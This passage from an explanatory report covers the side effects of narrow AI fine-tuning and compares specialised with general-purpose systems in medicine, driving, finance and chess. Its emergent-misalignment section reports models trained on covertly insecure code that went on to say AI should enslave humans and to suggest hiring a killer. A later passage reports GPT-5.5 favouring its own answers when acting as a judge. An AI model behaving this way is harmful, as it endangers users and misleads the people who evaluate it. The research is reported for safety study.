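| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
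| Everyday language | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0, so this report uses 51.0. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved its accuracy on everyday language. The index for everyday language was −41 after supervised fine-tuning and +29 after reinforcement learning.

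Huan and colleagues report high indices for other reasoning under both methods (69 and 80), but most of the gain from mathematics training came from one multiple-choice planning test. The model scored 10.7% on that test before training and over 65% afterwards. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so the original model may have failed partly because it did not answer in the expected form. Without the planning test, the index calculated from the listed scores is about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for supervised fine-tuning.

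The index also becomes erratic when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. In a second version of supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated shorter solutions and improved much less at mathematics. The second version's reported index for other reasoning was 742, although it scored no better on other reasoning than the first version.

Models trained by other groups showed the same contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning. All nine supervised models that Huan and colleagues list got worse at everyday language, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models improved. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −7.

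Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on text it wrote itself, so training mostly makes some of its existing habits more common. In supervised fine-tuning, it has to adopt another model's style. When asked to write a resignation email, the supervised model filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving an equation. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was also 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the damage may be due to that setting rather than the method.

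### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves more broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user tired of her husband hire a killer. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

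On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another language model judged the answers, and the count excluded those that made no sense.

Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find the cause. They trained one group of models on secure code, to check whether training on any code would cause misalignment. They trained another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None of these groups became misaligned in a similar way. They therefore suspect that the apparent intention matters more than the code itself, because secretly giving a customer unsafe code is bad behavior in a way that supplying an example for a class is not.

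The third control has not held up as well elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of openly available models in which the classroom version also raised misalignment above the original level. The paper's own measurements could not distinguish the classroom version from the plain insecure code.

Other kinds of training can produce the same effect as training on flawed code. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil, after removing that instruction from the data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used other narrowly harmful datasets and found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. According to Betley and colleagues, those datasets consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on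 extreme sports. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning.

### How common and how avoidable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed the result for GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They trained 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random settings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's group chose the original eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight.

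The largest comparison of datasets so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the subject of the training. If *r* is the share of bad answers before training and *r*′ the share afterwards, their score is

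(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The score is how much worse a model got, divided by how much worse it could have got, so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models had the lowest scores. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

The results at both extremes may have other explanations. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could not modify much of the machinery that passes information between words. Domingues and colleagues think this may explain why the model barely changed.

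The effect showed no clear link with model size across eight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected, but they saw the effect consistently only above 200 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible. The choice of training data may matter more than size, since training on bad medical advice affected even very small models.

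Researchers also disagree about prevention. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. By stopping early, they could avoid the misalignment and keep an average of 93% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because misalignment in the model they followed began to grow while its coding skill was still improving. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other training schedules and found none that clearly gave better conduct for the same success on the training data. Early stopping gives better conduct in exchange for a little of that success, which many developers would accept.

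Apparent cures for misalignment can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length in the training data. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick repair disappeared.

### Why a narrow change spreads

One explanation is that the model has already learned something like a villain's character from stories and arguments on the internet, and that training on bad examples brings it out. Betley and colleagues cite work which found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside models.

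Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They chose the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

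The form of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average, although the content was the same. If training had changed the model's character, the format should not have mattered so much. Their results fit better with ordinary generalisation, in which the effect of training weakens as inputs become less like the training data. Both accounts could be partly right, because a model might have a harmful character that only some questions bring out.

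On either account, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one job should also test it on other subjects. If a hospital trains a language model to write discharge letters, good letters are not evidence that the model still answers distressed patients safely. The risk in ordinary use is probably much lower than in these experiments, because the researchers deliberately used harmful data.

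### Models that were already broad

The mathematics and misalignment experiments show side effects of narrow training in models that were already general-purpose. Qwen3-14B could write some working code before reinforcement learning on the 47,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 30% to 41% afterwards. GPT-4o could already describe crimes in detail, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it volunteer such material. Li and colleagues could use the model's state before fine-tuning to predict where the harm would appear, which is further evidence that the narrow training acted on something already in the model.

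A system that was narrow from the start has far fewer abilities for such training to affect. A retinal screener cannot give marriage advice, however its maker retrains it on images of eyes, but a medical chatbot built on a general-purpose model can.

To find out whether narrow training itself produces general ability, researchers would have to teach an untrained network one task, then see whether it learned an unrelated task from fewer examples than a fresh network needed. None of these studies did that. The parity networks trained only on the hard task come closest to the right starting point, but they never learned that task, so they had no skill to transfer. The robot experiments measured how quickly networks learned new tasks, but only after those networks had trained on hundreds of others.

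## Head-to-head tests of specialised and general-purpose systems

Researchers can give a specialised system and a general-purpose model the same work to test how likely the second is to replace the first. Most of these tests are in medicine, and two of the largest led to opposite conclusions in June 2026.

Both June studies included OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. More than 950,000 American clinicians had used it by that month, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French summary of research published in *JAMA*. One study also included a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI. Both tools run on language models, so neither is narrow in the way a retinal screener is. Companies adapt such models through further training on medicine or through retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.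 The studies therefore compare language models with and without adaptation to medicine.

### The study that put general-purpose models ahead

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared the two tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They used 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which graders score responses against checklists. They also used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own secure version of GPT.

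Twelve doctors scored the answers to the hospital questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. This part of the study also included the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The table combines the doctors' scores with the benchmark results in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

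| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Hospital questions, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The exam questions are the weakest evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, and a model may have seen the answers in training because MedQA is public. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how OpenEvidence raised the training-data objection after publication.

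In the first version of the study, a preprint titled *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on tests that included OpenAI's own benchmark, HealthBench, and another OpenAI model did the grading. A peer reviewer called this circular. The team then replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This makes bias towards one company less likely, but the three graders were also the general-purpose models being tested.

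The hospital questions are much better evidence. Nobody had published them, so no model could have memorised the answers. All 12 doctors ranked the three general-purpose models above both clinical tools. The team added this test after the same reviewer objected that no doctors had judged any answers. The doctors often scored the same answer differently, but usually by no more than one point.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. A reference tool may be right to refuse when it has no good source, but a doctor with a patient waiting still needs an answer. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

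### The study that put OpenEvidence ahead

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 practising American doctors to compare OpenEvidence's answers to 620 real questions with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The NYU study used the same version of Gemini but older versions of GPT and Claude. Each doctor got questions from their own specialty, saw two unlabelled answers to each in the same layout, and judged which was better, or whether they were about equal, on five measures.

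OpenEvidence was heavily involved in the study. All 620 questions came from its users during one week in June. The company helped plan the data collection, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. But none of the researchers was affiliated with the company. They fixed their statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the result.

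The main score is the win difference:

win difference = percentage of comparisons won − percentage lost.

Doctors comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40.3%. OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5 was therefore +30.3 percentage points (45.0 − 14.7). A system's overall score is the average of its win differences against its three opponents. The table gives these scores for the main analysis, in which doctors saw the answers without citations.

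| Measure | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding, because every win for one system is a loss for another. The scores therefore rank the answers but don't show how good they are. Four systems that were nearly always right could produce the same row as four that were often wrong. Many of the preferences were also mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that doctors called "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from 24.7 to 9.6.

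Doctors might have recognised and favoured a tool they already used. OpenEvidence scored higher for accuracy among doctors with an account (33.8) than among the others (22.6), but it led in both groups. Longer answers also tended to win, which put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was shorter.

Bias in who took part is harder to rule out. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 (about 1.2%) completed the evaluation. They may have been unusually interested in such tools.

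### Why the results differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other, so newer general-purpose models can't explain the disagreement. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU team last tested it, and June, but the studies also differed in their questions, grading and how they accessed the tools.

Each team took its real questions from people who already used one of the competing products. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and use it for that. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, said that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a difficult case to a general-purpose model. A sample of OpenEvidence questions will therefore contain many look-ups, and a sample from a hospital's GPT may contain more open-ended problems,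 so neither is representative of what doctors need to know.

The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored far below the general-purpose models on it. But on 187 HealthBench questions, Feng and colleagues' doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers, giving it an accuracy score of +14.1. The NYU team used language models to grade each answer against a checklist, so a useful point missing from the checklist earned no credit. A doctor comparing two answers can take such a point into account.

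Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but ranked the other systems quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is a reason to distrust the NYU study's HealthBench scores, which came from models judging their own answers and those of competing systems, but not the scores its 12 doctors gave on the hospital questions.

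The NYU team typed its questions into the clinical tools' websites, but reached the general-purpose models through an application programming interface (API), a direct connection for software. A website may shorten an answer or add hidden instructions. Feng and colleagues had API access to all four systems and put every answer in the same layout, which may have helped OpenEvidence if its main weakness was presentation. However, most doctors presumably use the website, so the NYU method may better reflect the answers they get.

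After the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, been refused, and failed to disclose this. According to Spichak, they replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required and stood by their results. The raters did not know which system wrote each answer, so the charge matters less than it otherwise would. In a reply in *Nature Medicine*, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati made the more useful criticism that the benchmarks were too limited to support the study's conclusions. The NYU team had already narrowed its claims during peer review, suggesting only that for "particular tasks" scale may matter more than medical tuning.

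A third comparison, in November, gave a more mixed result. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems in Chinese. The two medical systems came first and second overall. Baichuan-M4 earned 56% of the available points, and OpenEvidence earned 45%, just ahead of the general-purpose model Kimi-K3. All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly, so they hardly differed in plain knowledge.

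The rankings changed with the task. Baichuan-M4 led and OpenEvidence came seventh when the question was explicit and included all the necessary facts, but OpenEvidence led when the systems received a full laboratory report and had to work out the problem for themselves. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from only two examples, one of which they accessed through its website.

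A hospital choosing between these products would therefore learn more from testing them on its own doctors' questions than from either headline result. It would need to repeat the test as the products change. Newer general-purpose models have come out since June, and in September OpenEvidence announced three new models for clinicians, along with one called Darwin that scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). A perfect score means that MedQA can no longer show which of the best systems is better.

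None of these comparisons measured whether patients did better, and performance in testing can differ greatly from performance in use. Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cites a study of language models as medical assistants for patients that found a difference of 61 percentage points.

### The same model with and without medical training

Comparing products mixes up the effect of medical adaptation with the quality of the underlying model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing medical models with the general-purpose models they are based on. It covers 61 models in all, and its main score is a win rate that reflects how each model did against the others across 19 benchmarks with checkable answers.

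| General-purpose model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped both Gemma models. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its parent model on these benchmarks but better on open-ended tasks, where it scored 0.568 and its parent scored 0.516. Overall, adaptation seems worthwhile.

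Even so, general-purpose models took the top places on both kinds of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the checkable benchmarks with 0.663, and GPT-5.2 led the open-ended ones. Baichuan-M2, an older medical model, shows how general-purpose models can overtake specialised ones. It beat the model it was adapted from by 0.552 to 0.500, although part of that gain may be due to training in step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3 30B, a newer general-purpose model of similar size, then narrowly overtook it on the checkable benchmarks, with 0.559. A company that adapts a model may lose its advantage to the next general-purpose release unless it keeps adapting.

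Many comparisons are unfair to medical models because the systems differ in more than their medical training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. It also notes that the systems differed in age, size and overall ability, so the result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning fails.

Very small systems can still outperform larger ones when a job depends on local rules. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, researchers trained MacBERT, a language model with 0.1 billion parameters, on one hospital's data to sort patients' requests. It beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is about 70 times larger, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. The comparison favoured MacBERT, because the larger models had no training on the hospital's data and were far from the best available.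 But a model can't work out from general medical knowledge which department of a particular hospital handles repeat prescriptions.

### Medical images

For images, DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs, was better than RETFound at detecting diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. RETFound was better at predicting heart failure, heart attacks and strokes from images of the eye, with AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for DINOv2. Perhaps a general knowledge of shapes and textures is enough to pick out signs of eye disease, while signs of heart disease in the retina are subtler.

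*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, which handles images and text, beat much larger general-purpose models on medical image tasks. Its smallest version cost about one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. Medical training reduced MedGemma's general ability only slightly, so it did not make the model narrow.

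### Financial text and loan records

In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly half financial documents and half general text. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan compared its published results with GPT-4's. On a set of conversational questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance, but it was a stronger model overall. As with the medical models, this shows that a better general-purpose model can outperform one trained on specialised data, but it doesn't show how much the financial data helped.

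In credit scoring, the input is usually a table with one row per borrower. Gradient boosting is the usual choice for strong performance. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Banks normally train such a model from scratch on data from their own loans.

In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published a test of a broader alternative, TabPFN, in *Nature*. They trained it on millions of artificial tables so that it could use a new table's labelled rows to predict the missing labels without further training. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

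TabPFN works on many kinds of tables but can't read an email, so replacing a separately trained credit model with it would give a bank a broader system that is still much narrower than a chatbot. The test also covered fairly small tables, and a large bank may have records of millions of loans.

### Driving

In 2024, Waymo researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, to take camera images and write out the path a car should follow. They called the result EMMA. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, EMMA planned paths closer to the human drivers' paths than earlier dedicated systems did.

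Matching a recording is much easier than driving. If a planned path drifts slightly towards the kerb, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a real car would have to recover. Other researchers had found that a simple network could score well on the same test using only the car's own recent motion, with no view of the road. EMMA also processed only a few images at a time, could not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power. Its result is good evidence that general training helps with planning, but it does not show that such a model could replace a complete driving system.

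Models without driving training have a more basic weakness, as they may answer questions about a road scene without relying on the image. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 models that handle images and text, including some adapted to driving. The models often gave plausible answers even when the researchers degraded or removed the images, which suggests that they were relying on general knowledge and the wording of the question. On a city street, a model can often be right by guessing "slow down for the pedestrian", but a driving system has to detect whether a pedestrian is there.

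### Chess

Chess is a clear case of a dedicated program keeping its lead. Stockfish, a chess engine, is rated above 3,600 on computer chess lists. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2,882, although the two scales are not exactly comparable.

In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament in which eight general-purpose models played each other without help from chess software. One model lost all four games of its match, each within eight moves, because it kept proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Newer models may play much better, but they would have to improve enormously on o3 to match the chess engine Stockfish.

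Chess suits specialised systems unusually well because the rules never change and a chess program can check millions of positions a second. A language model uses far more computation on each position. But a general-purpose model that can run other software doesn't need to play well itself, because it can pass the position to Stockfish and explain the recommended move to the user. This combination still relies on the narrow system to choose the move.

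## How deployed systems have widened in practice

Product histories show what developers had to change at each step, which head-to-head tests can't show because they compare systems at one moment. In the best-documented histories, a product became broader because its developers retrained it, combined it with other products or rebuilt it on a broader model. None of these histories includes a narrow product that began performing a second task without such work.

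### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations between September 1995 and June 2026. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, or about 35% a year. New versions of a product can have their own entries, so the list covers only about 1,195 distinct devices.

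| Period | Authorisations per year | Share in radiology | Specialties represented | Effective number of specialties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 2 | 36% | 11 | 7.7 |
| 2016–2019 | 48 | 62% | 15 | 3.8 |
| 2020–2022 | 135 | 86% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 2023–June 2026 | 279 | 77% | 16 | 2.7 |

The last column comes from the Shannon diversity index that Alshahrani calculated for each period:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

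where *p* is each specialty's share of the authorisations. The effective number, e^*H*, is how many equally common specialties would give the same index. By this measure the list was most varied before deep learning, when it had only 42 entries. Image-reading software then crowded out everything else, and other specialties have only partly caught up since 2023. Neurology, for example, went from six authorisations in 2020–2022 to 53 in the next period, mostly for surgical navigation and robotic guidance, or for analysing brain waves and sleep.

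This growth comes mostly from new products. A program that spots polyps during a colonoscopy is a new narrow device, and adding it required no change to the programs that read chest scans. The FDA's categories make it easier to add such products. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the list opened a category that later devices used, and 181 devices followed through the easier 510(k) route.

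Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, sorted 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes the three questions they used: whether the device assesses patients or helps treat them, whether its AI analyses or generates data, and what type of data it uses. Measuring things in images was still the most common use, though its share had fallen. More than 100 devices used AI to generate data, for example to produce a clear scan from a noisy one, but none used a large language model.

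The taxonomy can't show when a product expands to cover more diseases. AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* explains that the team assigned many labels by the FDA's product codes, one of which covers all software that flags urgent scans. Software that flags one condition would therefore get the same label as software that flags eleven.

### Aidoc's scan alerts

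Aidoc sells software that checks scans as they arrive and alerts radiologists to urgent ones. Its early products each looked for a single condition, such as rib fractures on CT scans. In late 2024 the company showed a new version of the rib-fracture alert. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc combines next-generation AI with Care1 Foundation Model to improve CT analysis* (2024), engineers had retrained the alert and added a layer of pre-training from CARE1, Aidoc's foundation model for CT scans. Aidoc announced in February 2025 that the FDA had cleared the new version.

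The new version still looked only for rib fractures, so for radiologists the job had not changed. This step was close to replacement, although CARE1 itself specializes in medical scans.

The product became broader a year later. HLTH's *Aidoc Wins FDA Nod for Comprehensive Foundation Model AI* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared 11 more conditions on the same family of models (an extension), and that Aidoc put them in one workflow with three cleared earlier (a combination). Aidoc's list of all 14 includes appendicitis, bowel obstruction and a tear in the aorta.

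Breadth makes false alarms harder to control. Aidoc gives the 11 conditions an average specificity of 98%, meaning that the software correctly stays silent on 98% of scans without the condition. If every condition had that specificity and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alert on a scan with none of the 11 would be

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20.

At a specificity of 90%, which might be tolerable in a single alert, the chance would be 69%. Errors probably overlap in practice, which lowers both figures, but a developer who adds conditions without improving accuracy still can't expect radiologists to keep paying attention.

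The accuracy figures come from a study that the FDA reviewed, although Aidoc chose which results to publicise. Even with a foundation model, Aidoc had to demonstrate the software's accuracy on the new conditions, and the FDA cleared the software for named conditions rather than for CT scans in general.

Other companies are taking the same approach. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a foundation-model product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Software that drafts the radiologist's report would be a bigger step, because its output is open-ended text. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to such tools from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough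 status gives a company earlier and closer contact with reviewers, but not permission to sell the device.

### The first authorised devices with language models

At least one device with a language model has reached the American market since Singh and colleagues' count. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, as a drug-dose calculator cleared on 23 December 2025. Six months later, the company announced what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods.

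A conventional program, not the language model, calculates the app's insulin doses. A doctor first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The program applies the doctor's rule, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, another law firm's note, says that the language model handles the conversation.

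The model could still cause harm by passing wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculator will compute correctly from the wrong number. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, identifies this as the main risk in this kind of design. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics cautioned that the company might be referring to a newer clearance, but Steptoe treats the December clearance as the one announced.

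The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc names a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. It records tests of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely, and lists no clinical studies. The agency compared UpDoc with an earlier insulin calculator that has the same intended use. It also authorised a change control plan that lets UpDoc add languages, insulins and features such as carbohydrate counting, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic. None of the plan's six categories mentions a change of language model.

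*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof. Valmed, which uses an OpenAI model to answer doctors' questions from a curated database of guidelines and published research. In 2025 it became the first language-model product to receive European certification as a class IIb medical device, which allowed doctors to use a language model closer to the clinical decision.

Prof. Valmed and UpDoc each began with a model that could do far more than the product allows. Their developers narrowed these models by choosing which documents they use, fixing their role in a larger program and limiting what users could ask of them. These products are evidence that general-purpose models are entering medicine under restriction, not that medical software is becoming general.

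### Waymo's operational design domain

Waymo has widened its service mainly by adding one place or condition at a time. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Waymo widened its San Diego service in stages. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove the human supervisors from its cars there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In August it received permission to offer rides (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). It began admitting people from a waiting list in September and opened to everyone on 14 October. Two weeks later it was adding almost 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly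 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo adds road types separately. Its Dallas service left out freeways and the airport when it opened to everyone in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says that the company was testing driverless cars at the airport terminals and would soon test them on the freeways, as the last step before taking passengers there. Fewer kinds of events happen on a freeway than on a city street, but a car at 65 mph needs much more distance to stop, and it can't just stop in its lane when its software can't interpret a situation.

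Weather also limits where and when the cars can operate. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported that the cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, while the company was still working on snow. Snow hides lane markings, covers sensors and lengthens braking distances, so engineers have to adapt the hardware as well as retrain the software. The public service in Denver, which opened in September 2026, is now entering its first winter.

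The domain can also shrink, as it did when Waymo stopped its freeway trips in November 2026. A map of Waymo's cities would have shown steady growth through the same month. Counting cities therefore overstates how much more the cars can do, especially when a new city has similar roads and weather to the old ones.

Waymo's newer models are more general than its early ones. In December 2025 the company described a foundation model for driving that includes a language-and-vision component fine-tuned from Google's Gemini. This component helps with rare scenes that require broader knowledge. For example, a burning vehicle may leave open a lane that a sensible driver would still avoid. Large "teacher" models also train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car. In February 2026 Waymo added a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, so that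 engineers can test events the fleet has rarely encountered.

Such models may reduce the work needed for each new city, but the product still does the same thing, which is to choose a path for a car. Waymo still has to test each extension on real roads and get any permission it needs. Testing the driving software in a simulated tornado is also only useful to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

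### Assistants in banks

Banks have mostly added general-purpose models alongside their narrow ones. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in the United Kingdom. Three-quarters used AI, up from 58% in the regulators' 2022 survey. Foundation models accounted for 17% of reported uses, so most uses still relied on other kinds of model.

Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. Only 2% of uses made decisions without any human involvement. Outside suppliers provided a third of uses, up from 17% in 2022, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The reliance on suppliers may be connected to this limited understanding, since a bank that uses a supplier's model often can't inspect its training data.

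The survey is good evidence of what firms were running in 2024 but poor evidence of how any single system changed, because the two surveys had different respondents and neither followed a particular model over time. The first also covered only 71 firms. A bank that added a writing assistant and kept its old fraud detector would look broader in the totals, even though the detector was as narrow as before.

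Morgan Stanley had a search tool that, by the bank's own account, could answer about 7,000 questions. In 2023 it introduced an assistant for its financial advisers, based on GPT-4, that could answer questions from a collection of about 100,000 documents. Engineers connected the model to the documents, so they did not have to write an answer for each question. Advisers and other experts graded the assistant's answers so that the team could improve the search and the instructions.

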